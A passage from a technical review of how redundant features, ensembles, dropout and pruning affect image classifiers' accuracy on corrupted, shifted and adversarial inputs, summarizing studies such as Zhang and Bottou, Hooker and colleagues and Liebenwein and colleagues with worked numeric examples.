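Going from one network to ten added 2.8 points on ImageNet, compared with 11.7 on iNaturalist and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 3.2 points but removed a third of the errors, while the gain on ImageNet removed about a ninth.

The network with wider layers has more parameters than the ten joined networks and matches them on ImageNet, but it scores 11 points lower on iNaturalist, so size does not explain the difference.

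In the second row of the table, four ResNet-50s trained together do no better on ImageNet than a single one, even though they have the same structure as four trained separately. When Zhang and Bottou tested the four parts one at a time, one reached 74% on ImageNet and the others reached 9%, 1% and 0.4%. One part had learned nearly the whole task, which is what gradient starvation would produce. Evidently, giving a network room for redundant features is not enough to make it learn them.

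Further training can also remove the benefit of joining several networks' features. Fine-tuning continues to adjust a trained network's features, usually on a smaller dataset for a new task. When Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned ten joined networks together on iNaturalist, accuracy was 64.4%, about the same as for one fine-tuned network (64.2%). When they fine-tuned each network separately and then joined the features, accuracy was 69.1%.

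Some useful features seem to appear during training and then vanish. Zhang and Bottou saved five snapshots at intervals during a single training run with large update steps, and joined their features. On new categories with only one or five examples each, the joined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot, so the final network doesn't contain every useful feature learned during the run.

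In one experiment, Zhang and Bottou kept the labels fixed and changed only the images. They used Camelyon17, a set of tumour images from five hospitals that may use different devices and procedures. They trained on three of the hospitals and tested on another. Networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. Starting from the joined features of twenty networks raised the average to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5, so part of the gain may come from reducing random variation between runs. An earlier method called Bonsai, which reweights the training data so that the features already found are no longer sufficient, did slightly better (78.2%).

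Running twenty networks also takes twenty times as much computation as running one. Zhang and Bottou trained one network of ordinary size to reproduce the outputs of all twenty, a procedure called distillation. It reached 73.2% on the tumour images, about two-thirds of the gain from using all twenty. An ordinary network can therefore hold at least some of the extra features, even though ordinary training leaves them out.

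Deliberately making networks differ might help more than relying on the chance differences between random seeds. Yunis confirmed that joined networks with different seeds beat a single large network on unfamiliar image tasks, then tried several ways to make the networks differ more. Restricting how the weights could change during training did no better than using different seeds. Penalizing networks for judging the same pairs of images to be similar substantially improved results under linear probing. In language models, however, neither that penalty nor three other methods achieved a lower loss on out-of-distribution text than an ensemble whose members differed only in their seeds. Separate training runs may already supply most of the variety that is easy to get in language models, or the image methods may not suit text.

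### Networks that differ only on unfamiliar inputs

Combining networks can help only if equally good networks differ in some way that the training data do not reveal. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports such differences in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Networks with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions to the same tasks, even though their outputs during training were the same.

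*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is the large study that Paclet and Duprat mention. "Solution degeneracy" here means variety between separately trained networks, like the variety between crabs. The researchers trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, stopping when the networks reached the same low error. In one task, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay of 5 to 20 steps and has to report which was larger. The researchers then doubled this delay, or the length of the whole trial for the other tasks, and measured the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

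The networks did diverge on these longer trials, but larger networks and those trained on harder tasks diverged less. Two penalties used to simplify networks, one that pushes individual weights to zero and one that leaves the weights with only a few strong directions, also reduced the divergence. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of features the task doesn't need, which makes separate networks more likely to reach the same solution.

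A smaller spread does not by itself show greater robustness, since fifty networks that all failed equally badly on the longer delay would have a spread of zero. The result does imply that the penalties make performance on that delay depend less on which network one happens to train. It may also mean that simplified networks gain less from being combined in an ensemble, because they vary less, but the study did not test this.

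Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found that their networks' solutions varied so little that they had to create variety themselves. In one task, a network had to keep a running total of one of two noisy signals, with a separate cue indicating which. They trained forty ordinary networks on this task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. All forty learned the same kind of solution, in which the network stores the total by settling at a point along a line of nearly stable states.

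To get a different solution, they trained a new network with a penalty on how well its internal activity could predict the activity of the first. The direction of prediction matters because, if they had penalized how well the first network predicts the second, the second could have kept a full copy of the old solution and lowered the penalty by adding irrelevant activity. With their penalty, the new network solved the task using oscillating activity. Solutions found this way sometimes did better than ordinary ones on difficult or out-of-distribution versions of the tasks.

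The two studies are compatible, since networks that share a general mechanism can still differ in how accurately they hold a value for twice the usual time. Qian and Pehlevan's result shows that the solution training finds first isn't always the one that performs best under a shift. But their alternative networks had a different solution in place of the usual one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network with both would have done better than a network with only one.

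### Dropout

Dropout discourages dependence on a single cue without the cost of training several networks. *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data* (2017) describes it as an efficient way of combining many models, because each training step uses a different random part of the network. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, set the output of every unit in a layer to zero with some fixed probability. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) used 50% for internal units and 20% for inputs.
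2. Compute the network's answer from the units that remain. In the version now common, divide their outputs by the probability of keeping a unit, so that the layer's average output stays the same.
3. Update the weights. The units that were off take no part in this update.
4. Draw a new random selection for the next example.
5. After training, leave every unit on. (The older version skips the division in step 2 and multiplies the outputs by the keep probability at this point.)

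With dropout, a unit that is useful only together with one particular other unit is often left without it, so training favors units that are useful in many combinations. Dropout also trains the network with some units missing, which is relevant to how well the network tolerates internal damage.

The two-cue example shows what happens to redundant cues. With a keep probability of 0.5, each cue arrives at double strength half the time and not at all the other half. Its average is still y, but its random appearance adds variance in proportion to its squared weight. The expected squared error becomes

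(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + w₂²

A model that uses only cue 1 does best with w₁ = ½. Its error is 0 when the cue is present and 1 when it is absent, so the average is ½. A model that uses both cues does best with w₁ = w₂ = ⅓. In the four equally likely cases (both cues present, only the first, only the second, neither), its estimates are 4y/3, 2y/3, 2y/3 and 0. The errors are 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1, which average ⅓. The two models were tied without dropout, but with dropout the model that uses both cues has a lower error even on the training distribution, so minimizing training error now favors using the second cue.

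There is a price. Once every unit is on, weights of ⅓ and ⅓ give an estimate of only 2y/3, which means an error of 1/9 on familiar data that either cue could have predicted perfectly. More cues reduce this cost. For k identical cues and keep probability p, the dropout loss is

(1 − Σw)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σw²

and at the minimum the weights add up to k/(k + (1 − p)/p). If dropout removes 90% of the units, two cues recover only 18% of y, while a hundred recover 92%. Heavy dropout is therefore workable only in a network that already has many overlapping features.

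The second term of this loss has the same form as weight decay on ready-made cues. Zhang and Bottou point out that in a linear model, dropout, weight decay and an ensemble trained on random subsets of the features all encourage the use of more features. In a deep network, however, weight decay on the inner layers penalizes building an extra cue, whereas dropout penalizes depending on any one cue, no matter how hard the others are to build.

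### Fine-tuning with very large dropout

Zhang and Bottou used this difference to look for features that ordinary training neglects. They distinguish strongly relevant features, which lower the training error even when all the others are present, from weakly relevant ones, which lower it only when some of the others are missing. Ordinary training keeps the strongly relevant features. Dropout removes some features during training, which makes weakly relevant ones useful, and removing more units makes more of them useful. Zhang and Bottou hope that some of these features will still work after the data change.

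The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four smaller collections of images. Each collection has four parts with the same labels but different styles or sources, such as photographs and sketches of dogs and elephants. They fine-tuned on three parts while dropping 90% of the features in the layer just before the output, then tested on the fourth. They chose all other settings by accuracy on the three parts used for fine-tuning.

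A ResNet-50 with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 72.0% accuracy on the unfamiliar parts of the four collections. Ensembles, and networks made by averaging the weights of several models, reached between 72.3% and 72.9%. Fine-tuning with 90% dropout reached 74.0%, and adding an ensemble raised that only to 74.6%. A vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, gained less. Its average rose from 70.5% to 71.4%, and it did not improve on one of the four collections.

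These improvements are modest and depend on the features the network already has. When Zhang and Bottou trained a network from scratch on one of the collections, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images. They also compared two networks of the same design, both pretrained on ImageNet. One was trained on images with simple alterations and the other on the same images with a much wider range of alterations, which presumably gave it more varied features. Dropout raised the first network's accuracy by 0.6 points and the second's by 2.0. The second network was more accurate with ordinary fine-tuning (72.0%) than the first was with dropout (70.6%).

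Zhang and Bottou conclude that heavy dropout can get a network to use features it already has but makes it hard to create new ones. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes a large network only slightly, so it is close to fitting weights to existing cues, and dropout then behaves much as it does in the two-cue example. Their evidence is the pattern of accuracies, and directly counting the features each network uses would be a stronger test of the explanation.

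For the same reason, a dropout rate that works in one setting may not work in another. A rate of 90% is useful with a rich pretrained network but harmful at the start of training. Even the moderate rates used in early work slowed training. According to *Representation Learning on Large and Small Data*, dropout in two layers of the image classifier AlexNet roughly doubled the number of training steps it needed, but the network overfitted substantially without it.

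### When the extra features are misleading

In the two-cue table, discarding cue 2 is the better choice if cue 1 is reliable and cue 2 is spurious, like the road under a car. The case for keeping redundant features has so far been based on the assumption that all cues are equally reliable.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found a related problem. They trained image classifiers of increasing size on data in which a spurious cue usually matched the label. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared in front of water. During training, they gave extra weight to the rare exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. Once the networks were large enough to fit the training set perfectly, making them even larger improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the exceptions.

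The proposed explanation is that a large network can memorize examples that don't fit the usual pattern. If it relies on the background, it has to memorize only the few birds that appear against unusual backgrounds. If it relies on a noisier but more dependable feature of the bird itself, it may have to memorize more examples, and training tends to favor the solution that requires less memorizing. Removing some of the typical examples worked better than giving extra weight to the rare ones. The study shows that a network can use spare capacity to keep relying on a misleading cue, but it varied network size rather than the number of redundant features, so it doesn't show that the features themselves caused the harm.

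Networks can also learn spurious features faster. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed a small network with one invariant feature, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and one spurious feature. In their illustration, the invariant feature matches the label 75% of the time, while the spurious one matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They proved that ordinary training learns both features but strengthens the spurious one more at every step.

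The network still contains the invariant feature, however. Their result, Chen and colleagues argue, explains why researchers can often repair a network that relies on misleading features by refitting only its final layer on a small set of unbiased data. This repair works only if the network has already learned the invariant feature. Chen and colleagues also showed that a well-known training method meant to favor invariant features cannot learn features that earlier training missed.

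The paper's method, FeAT, therefore collects features first and selects among them later. It repeatedly divides the training examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong, then trains on the wrong ones to add new features and on the right ones to preserve old features. This improved results on coloured digits and on six datasets with natural shifts.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) give a stronger reply to the objection in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They argue that even spurious features can help if there are enough of them and they fail in different ways. They studied a method that averages the weights of a pretrained image model with those of its fine-tuned version. On five variants of ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified many images that both the pretrained and fine-tuned models got wrong.

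In their example, two models classify animals as dogs, cows or camels. Both models use the animal's shape. The first also uses the background (dogs on floors, cows on grass, camels on sand), and the second also uses the fur (black for dogs, spotted for cows, brown for camels). Given a brown dog on grass, the first model gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and answers cow. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and answers camel. Averaging the scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined answer is dog, which is correct. This works because the shape raises the dog score in both models, while the background and fur raise the scores of different wrong answers.

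In Lin and colleagues' model of distribution shift, each spurious cue breaks independently with probability p, and a broken cue points to one of the three animals at random. With the scores above, a single model is wrong whenever its cue points to the wrong animal, which happens with probability 2p/3. The average is wrong only when both cues point to the same wrong animal, which happens with probability 2p²/9. For p = 0.3, averaging reduces the error rate from 20% to 2%.

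This correction depends on the models having similar confidence. If the second model's scores are three times as large, the totals for the brown dog are 1.6 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 1.8 for camel, so the combined answer is camel, which is wrong again. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were overconfident on unfamiliar images. Restraining confidence during fine-tuning raised the averaged model's accuracy on the five variants by about 1.9 points.

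Averaging models also helps more when there are more than two possible answers. If the only choices are tumour and no tumour, two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, and averaging cannot correct them. Averaging can still help when only one model is wrong.

The assumption that the failures are independent is much stronger. If the background and the fur always misled in the same direction, the average would be wrong 20% of the time, just like either model alone. Photographs from another country might show different roads, number plates and houses all at once. A network that had learned all three as signs of a car would then have three features that failed together, and it would do better with one good wheel detector.

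## What pruning does to accuracy on corrupted and shifted images

Weight decay and gradient starvation can keep redundant features from forming. Pruning removes them from a network that has already learned them. Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Train the full network.
2. Score every weight for importance and set the lowest-scoring ones permanently to zero.
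3. Retrain the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network is small enough.

A network's sparsity is the share of its weights that are zero. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, sparsity reaches 49% after three rounds and 89% after ten. Some methods instead remove weights gradually during the first training run.

The simplest score is a weight's absolute size, and pruning by it is called magnitude pruning. Other scores use data. One multiplies the weight by the typical output of its input unit. *Understanding Robustness Lottery* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes another, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. For a weight w, where the loss has slope g and curvature h, the estimate is |−gw + ½hw²|. At the end of training g is close to zero, so the estimate is roughly ½hw².

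Magnitude scores and data-based scores can disagree about which weights to prune. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and multiplies a feature that is usually 0.1, while another is 0.2 and multiplies a feature that is usually 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the second weight, although it contributes four times as much to the next layer (0.2 against 0.05). A data-based score would favor keeping the second weight, but it only reflects the data used to compute it. A feature that stays near zero on clear photographs and becomes active in fog will score close to zero on clear photographs and may be pruned, however useful it is in fog. Retraining on clear photographs then provides no signal for rebuilding it.

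Structured pruning removes filters, which are small pattern detectors that an image network applies at every position. Removing them saves time on ordinary hardware, whereas zeroing scattered weights saves time only with special hardware or software.

Lottery-ticket methods search for a sparse subnetwork that trains well from its own starting weights. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that large random networks contain such subnetworks, which they called winning tickets. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues distinguish two families of methods that grew out of this idea. Rewinding methods prune in rounds, and after each round they either return the surviving weights to their starting values or restart the learning-rate schedule. Initialization methods leave the random starting weights untrained and learn only which ones to keep. Some also reduce each kept weight to one of two values.

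### Larger losses on noisy images

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. They consist of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images to which a program has added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions at five levels of severity.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on clean ImageNet photographs while gradually removing the smallest weights. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on twelve corruptions, with the three kinds of random noise averaged separately from the rest.

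| Weights removed | Clean images | Nine other corruptions | Three kinds of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 52.9 | 43.8 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 50.8 | 39.9 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 47.8 | 29.7 |

Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 4 points on clean images, 14 points on images with noise, and 5 points on the nine other corruptions, which included blur and fog. Most of the extra loss on corrupted images was therefore in the noise family.

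Hooker and colleagues report these losses as percentages of the unpruned network's accuracy, which makes losses look larger on harder tests. The most heavily pruned networks were 5.4 points less accurate than the unpruned network on both brightness changes and zoom blur, but this is a 7.7% loss for brightness and a 14.5% loss for zoom blur, because the unpruned network was much less accurate on zoom blur. The effect is extreme on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Accuracy fell by 60%, from 0.89% to 0.36%, a difference of about 40 photographs. The share of photographs whose true label was among the network's five best guesses fell from 7.6% to 4.5%, which is firmer evidence of a loss.

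The experiment also lacks a smaller, normally trained network with 72.6% accuracy for comparison, so the loss on noise might come from lower overall accuracy rather than from pruning itself. This matters less at 70% sparsity, where clean accuracy had hardly changed, but the extra loss on noise there was only about 2 points.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images that networks classify differently after pruning. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity and compared the pruned networks' most common prediction for each image with that of the unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, the predictions differed on 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. These images were already difficult for the unpruned networks, whose accuracy was 40% on them and 81% on the rest.

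They then asked 85 volunteers to describe a sample of images without knowing which ones pruning had affected. Compared with the unaffected images, the affected ones more often required a fine distinction between similar categories (44% against 9%), showed several objects (59% against 40%) or had a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). So pruning does the most damage to rare and difficult cases, as expected if the deleted weights served features that are useful for only a few training images. But some of the changed answers concern photographs with no single right answer, such as a canoe with a paddle in it.

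At low sparsity, chance probably explains much of the change. Pruning 30% of the weights changed the most common answer on 1,819 images. Storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32 changed it on 2,019, even though this deletes nothing and left accuracy at 76.65%. The researchers also tested whether accuracy in each of the 1,000 categories rose or fell relative to overall accuracy. It did in 68 categories at 30% sparsity, but about 50 would pass their significance threshold by chance. At 90% sparsity it did in 637, too many for chance to explain.

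Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, does less uneven damage than pruning doesn't hold at equal accuracy. They based it on the most aggressive form of quantization, which affected 119 categories. That version was 76.46% accurate, the same as the networks with 30% of their weights pruned, which had 68 affected categories.

### Prune potential

Liebenwein and colleagues turned the question around and asked how much of a network one can remove before accuracy suffers. A network's prune potential on a distribution D is the largest share of its weights that pruning and retraining can remove while

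error of pruned network on D − error of full network on D ≤ δ

They set δ at 0.5 percentage points. If the removed weights were redundant under all conditions, the prune potential would be the same on clean and corrupted images. The table gives the prune potential in percent, with corruptions of medium severity. The first three networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the last classifies ImageNet images.

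| Network | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG-16 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| WRN-16-8 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.8 | 63.6 | 13.7 | 13.5 |

VGG-16 and WRN-16-8 can both lose 98% of their weights without harm to their accuracy on clean images. On corrupted images, this removable share, called the prune potential, stays nearly the same for WRN-16-8 but falls by 17 percentage points for VGG-16, a difference that tests on clean images would not show. For the three kinds of random noise, the prune potential of ResNet-20 fell almost to zero, so even light pruning could harm its accuracy on noisy images.

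A fall in prune potential shows that accuracy starts to drop at a lower sparsity, but not how far it drops. A hypothetical network might have 92% accuracy on clean images and 70% on noisy ones before pruning, 92% and 69.6% at 40% sparsity, and 91.6% and 68% at 85% sparsity. If its accuracy on noisy images keeps dropping between 40% and 85% sparsity, its prune potential is at least 85% on clean images and not much more than 40% on noisy ones. Despite this large gap, pruning to 85% lowers accuracy on noisy images by 2 points.

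Liebenwein and colleagues also calculated how many more points of accuracy the pruned network loses to corruption than the full network does. For ResNet-20, the difference reached about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning. In Hooker and colleagues' data, the difference is about 3 points at 90% sparsity. Pruning by these methods therefore increases the accuracy lost to corruption, but moderately on average. The results also varied more between runs as sparsity rose.

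Pruned networks seem to classify images in the same way as the full network they came from, but with fewer weights. Liebenwein and colleagues masked all but the 10% of pixels that mattered most to the full network. Networks pruned from it could still classify the masked images confidently, but a separately trained network of the same design could not.

Liebenwein and colleagues next added nine corruptions to the images used for training and retraining, then tested the networks on the other corruptions. This restored much of the lost prune potential, although for some corruptions it stayed lower or varied widely. Both groups of corruptions included noise, blur, weather and digital effects, so the test images were still fairly familiar. The researchers concluded that a smaller network can still represent what it needs to handle corruptions but must learn it from corrupted examples, whereas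 a larger one gets some protection without them. They advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use.

### Sparse networks that beat dense ones

In the same year, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, compared six pruning methods on CIFAR-10-C at sparsities from 50% to 95%. The two traditional methods, gradual magnitude pruning and pruning followed by fine-tuning, lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Lottery-ticket methods could raise it above that of a dense network with the same architecture. (The paper's headline result compares different architectures, so it is weaker evidence about pruning.)

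To find out when this happens, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues sorted corruptions by spatial frequency, or how fine a pattern they alter. Brightness changes affect large areas at once and have low frequency, blur and pixelation are in the middle, and random noise has high frequency because it changes each pixel separately. On low-frequency corruptions, a pruned network's accuracy on clean images predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones well. Initialization tickets were unusually robust to high-frequency corruptions, and among them the networks with lower clean accuracy sometimes did better on noise. This advantage may not extend to natural shifts, because CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test photographs, differs from CIFAR-10 mostly at low frequencies.

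They then looked for a property of the networks that would explain the pattern. In one test, they changed the strengths of one photograph's frequencies to those of another in 100 small steps. The outlines stay recognizable because they depend mostly on how the frequencies line up, so a robust network should keep its original answer for many steps. This measure sometimes predicted accuracy on corrupted images, particularly for initialization tickets, but neither it nor the other measures explained most of the variation under noise. The sensitivity of a network's outputs to tiny input changes was rarely a good predictor.

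Other researchers found little effect in either direction. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned weights, filters or channels from five CIFAR-10 classifiers at ratios of up to 70%, then fine-tuned them for 40 rounds. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed the same or improved slightly in every case except a 164-layer ResNet, which got worse once it had lost about 60% of its channels. Some of these ratios overstate how much the researchers removed. For filter pruning in a 110-layer ResNet, 70% means 70% of the filters in selected layers in the first third of the network. The study also averages over all corruptions, so gains on other corruptions could hide a loss on noise.

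In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared densely trained networks with sparse networks trained from scratch rather than pruned from dense ones. Dynamic sparse training starts with some connections missing. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest remaining weights and adds the same number of connections elsewhere, either at random or where the gradient is largest. At sparsities of 10% to 40%, three versions of this method matched or beat dense training in all nine main comparisons. For images, the gains ranged from 0 to 1.1 points.

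The gains were largest for noise. When Wu and colleagues removed the fine detail from test images, the sparse networks suffered less than the dense ones, whereas removing the coarse structure hurt both about equally. They concluded that sparse training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise disrupts.

Differences of this size depend on which dense network is used for comparison. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues report 38.7% accuracy for a sparse ResNet-50 and 38.4% for their dense one, so the sparse network is 0.3 points better. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 38.7% beside a dense ResNet-50 that scores 39.2%, which makes the sparse network 0.5 points worse.

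With both dynamic sparse training and initialization tickets, the remaining connections are trained together without the missing ones, so no features are removed from a finished network. These results are good evidence that a sparse network can be robust, but they don't show that deleting learned features is harmless.

### What could reconcile the results

The amount of pruning explains part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues report gains at 10% sparsity on ImageNet and at roughly 30% to 70% on two smaller datasets, while Hooker and colleagues report large losses at 90%. But networks differ in how much pruning they tolerate, and size alone does not predict it. VGG-16 is a large network for CIFAR-10 and still lost much of its prune potential under corruption. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) tested four networks on 17 sets of distorted images and found that the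 smaller networks stayed more stable under pruning than the larger ones.

The pruning method also matters, though method names can mislead. Liebenwein and colleagues retrained with the full original training schedule, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding, a method that Diffenderfer and colleagues count among the lottery tickets. It did poorly in one study and well in the other, but the studies used different networks and different measures. A network can gain accuracy on average over all corruptions and still exceed a 0.5-point limit on accuracy loss for noise.

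The most puzzling disagreement is about noise. Pruning did the most harm on noisy images in Hooker and colleagues' networks, while sparse training did the most good on them in Wu and colleagues'. Both results are possible if the effect depends on which features survive. Suppose a network recognizes a car by averaging eight detectors that all give the same answer on clear photographs. Noise adds an independent error to each detector's answer, with variance 0.1 for the two that respond to broad shapes and variance 1 for the six that respond to fine detail.

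| Detectors kept | Variance of the average under noise |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.10 |
| The two broad ones | 0.05 |
| Two fine ones | 0.50 |

All three networks are equally accurate on clear photographs, and the two pruned ones are the same size. Under noise, one pruned network has half the original error and the other has five times as much. Magnitude pruning followed by retraining on clear photographs does not directly select for the better pair. Adding noisy images to the retraining data does, which fits what Liebenwein and colleagues found when they tried it. The example assumes that errors are independent, which would not be true for copies of one detector.

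### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, which were standard at the time, but many current image models are vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and pass the tokens through layers that alternate between exchanging information across patches and processing each patch separately.

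How a transformer was trained affects how much of it one can remove. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) deleted parts of layers from several models without retraining. DeiT-Base has the same architecture as ViT-Base but a different training recipe, and it tolerated about twice as many deletions before its accuracy collapsed. The models also differed in which type of layer was more dispensable. These tests used only clean ImageNet images.

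Nguyen and Cheung (2026), in *When Token Compression Breaks*, also tested corrupted images, but on segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel. They compared two ways to reduce computation in a DeiT-Base model. Structural pruning removes attention heads and internal units. Token compression merges patches of the image, which discards some information about the input but leaves the network's features in place. They fine-tuned every version in the same way and compared versions that needed about the same computation. Scores measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, with 100 being perfect. The datasets were ADE20K, which contains everyday scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes.

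| Version | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, corrupted | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 47.2 | 35.6 | 78.3 | 63.3 |
| Mild pruning | 47.9 | 36.3 | 78.1 | 61.8 |
| Heavy pruning | 45.3 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 58.8 |
| Heavy merging (ToMe) | 23.9 | 16.9 | 64.5 | 50.6 |
| Heavy merging (CTS) | 42.2 | 32.7 | 73.8 | 61.0 |

The heavy versions use between a quarter and a third of the original computation. Nguyen and Cheung conclude that structural pruning degrades more smoothly and preserves robustness better at high compression. This is clearly true compared with ToMe, a general-purpose merging method. But the performance of CTS, which merges neighbouring patches that probably belong to the same kind of object, is evidence against it. CTS scored 2 points higher than heavy pruning on corrupted street scenes, despite scoring 3 points lower on clean ones.

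The results for the pruned models match the older pattern. Mild pruning did no harm on ADE20K and may have helped slightly. On Cityscapes, heavy pruning lowered the score by 1.5 points on clean images and 4.5 on corrupted ones, so testing only on clean images would have missed two-thirds of the damage. Combining moderate pruning with moderate merging, which removes a different kind of redundancy, scored 60.7 on corrupted Cityscapes images, better than heavy pruning alone using the same amount of compute.

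Other recent work on transformers focuses on tokens. Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-and-Merge*, report that discarding some patches and merging others without retraining kept predictions stable under common image transformations. Discarding patches might even help when the background is misleading. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) cites an earlier method that seemed to suppress spurious features this way, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

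### Keeping the stable features and varying them

If the effect of pruning depends on which features survive, it makes sense to choose them by how they respond to corrupted images. Yang and colleagues first tested whether this matters. They passed clean and corrupted versions of the same images through a trained ResNet-18 and scored each filter in its first stage by

size of the change in the filter's output ÷ size of the change in the image

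A low score means the feature is stable. The researchers then switched off either the more stable half of the filters or the less stable half, and refitted the final layer on clean images. Networks that kept the stable half lost less accuracy to corruption. Both versions had the same number of filters, so the difference came from which ones remained. The difference in accuracy lost does not by itself show which version was more accurate on corrupted images, but this comparison tests the idea more directly than any comparison of sparsity levels.

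Their training method, also called Suppress and Diversify, keeps the network at full size:

1. During the first few rounds of training, compare the first-stage filters' outputs on clean and corrupted images after each round, and remember the most stable set.
2. Keep the more stable half of that set and discard the rest.
3. Fill the empty places with altered copies of the kept filters, made by shuffling their input channels and then flipping or transposing their weights.
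4. Continue training as usual.

Flipping a filter that detects an edge with light on the left produces one that detects an edge with light on the right. The replacements are therefore related to the originals but not duplicates, and further training can make them differ more. The method replaces fragile features with something closer to what this report calls degeneracy than to pure redundancy.

A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 42.7% on ImageNet-C, up from 39.2%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Its accuracy on corrupted images therefore improved both in absolute terms and relative to its clean accuracy, the two conditions that Taori and colleagues set for a useful change. It is unclear how much of the gain came from discarding fragile filters and how much from varying the stable ones. Because the method uses corrupted images to choose its filters, part of the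 gain may come from that extra information.

Gains were smaller for transformers. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, a small vision transformer's average error across four corrupted test sets fell from 77.2 to 76.2 on a standard scale. On the set modelled on ImageNet-C, it fell only from 76.2 to 76.1. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points, so the trade-off seen in ResNet-50 did not appear.

Yang and colleagues also tested six segmentation networks on real photographs of streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Two improved clearly, by 1.6 and 3.8 points, and the other four changed by 0.3 points or less. One of those four, Mask2Former, lost 0.2 points on these photographs, although it had gained 6.3 points on street scenes with synthetic corruption.

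## How compression can raise sensitivity to adversarial inputs

ImageNet-C applies the same corruptions regardless of which network will classify the images. An attacker instead looks for the change that most increases one particular network's error. A network can therefore handle noise well on average and still fail on a tiny change in a direction to which it is sensitive.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that compressible networks tend to have such directions. In a compressible layer, a few units or directions account for most of the weights, which is why an engineer can delete the rest cheaply. Those few also amplify any input change that lines up with them. (Interference between overlapping features is another proposed cause of adversarial examples.)

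### How much a layer can amplify a change

The strengths of a weight matrix's separate directions, which Yunis tracked during training, are called its singular values. A 100×100 matrix has 100 perpendicular input directions, and it stretches or shrinks each one by the matching singular value. The theory also uses these quantities:

- The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.
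- The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and so the most that the matrix can lengthen any change in its input.
- The Lipschitz constant describes a whole network. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it.

Barsbey and colleagues describe how concentrated the singular values are with three numbers. The k largest values are the dominant ones, ε is the share of the singular values' total that lies outside those k, and β measures how unequal the dominant ones are (the smallest of them is 1 − β times the largest). For an h×h matrix W, they prove that

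‖W‖₂ ≤ ((1 − ε)/(1 − β)) × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. For weights of a given overall size, the bound rises when fewer singular values dominate or when the dominant ones become more unequal.

If a 100×100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 10 and its 100 singular values are equal, each is 1, because 100 × 1² = 10². If only four singular values are nonzero and those four are equal, each must be 5 to give the same norm, because 4 × 5² = 10².

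| | 100 equal singular values | Four equal singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Typical amplification of random noise | 1 | 1 |
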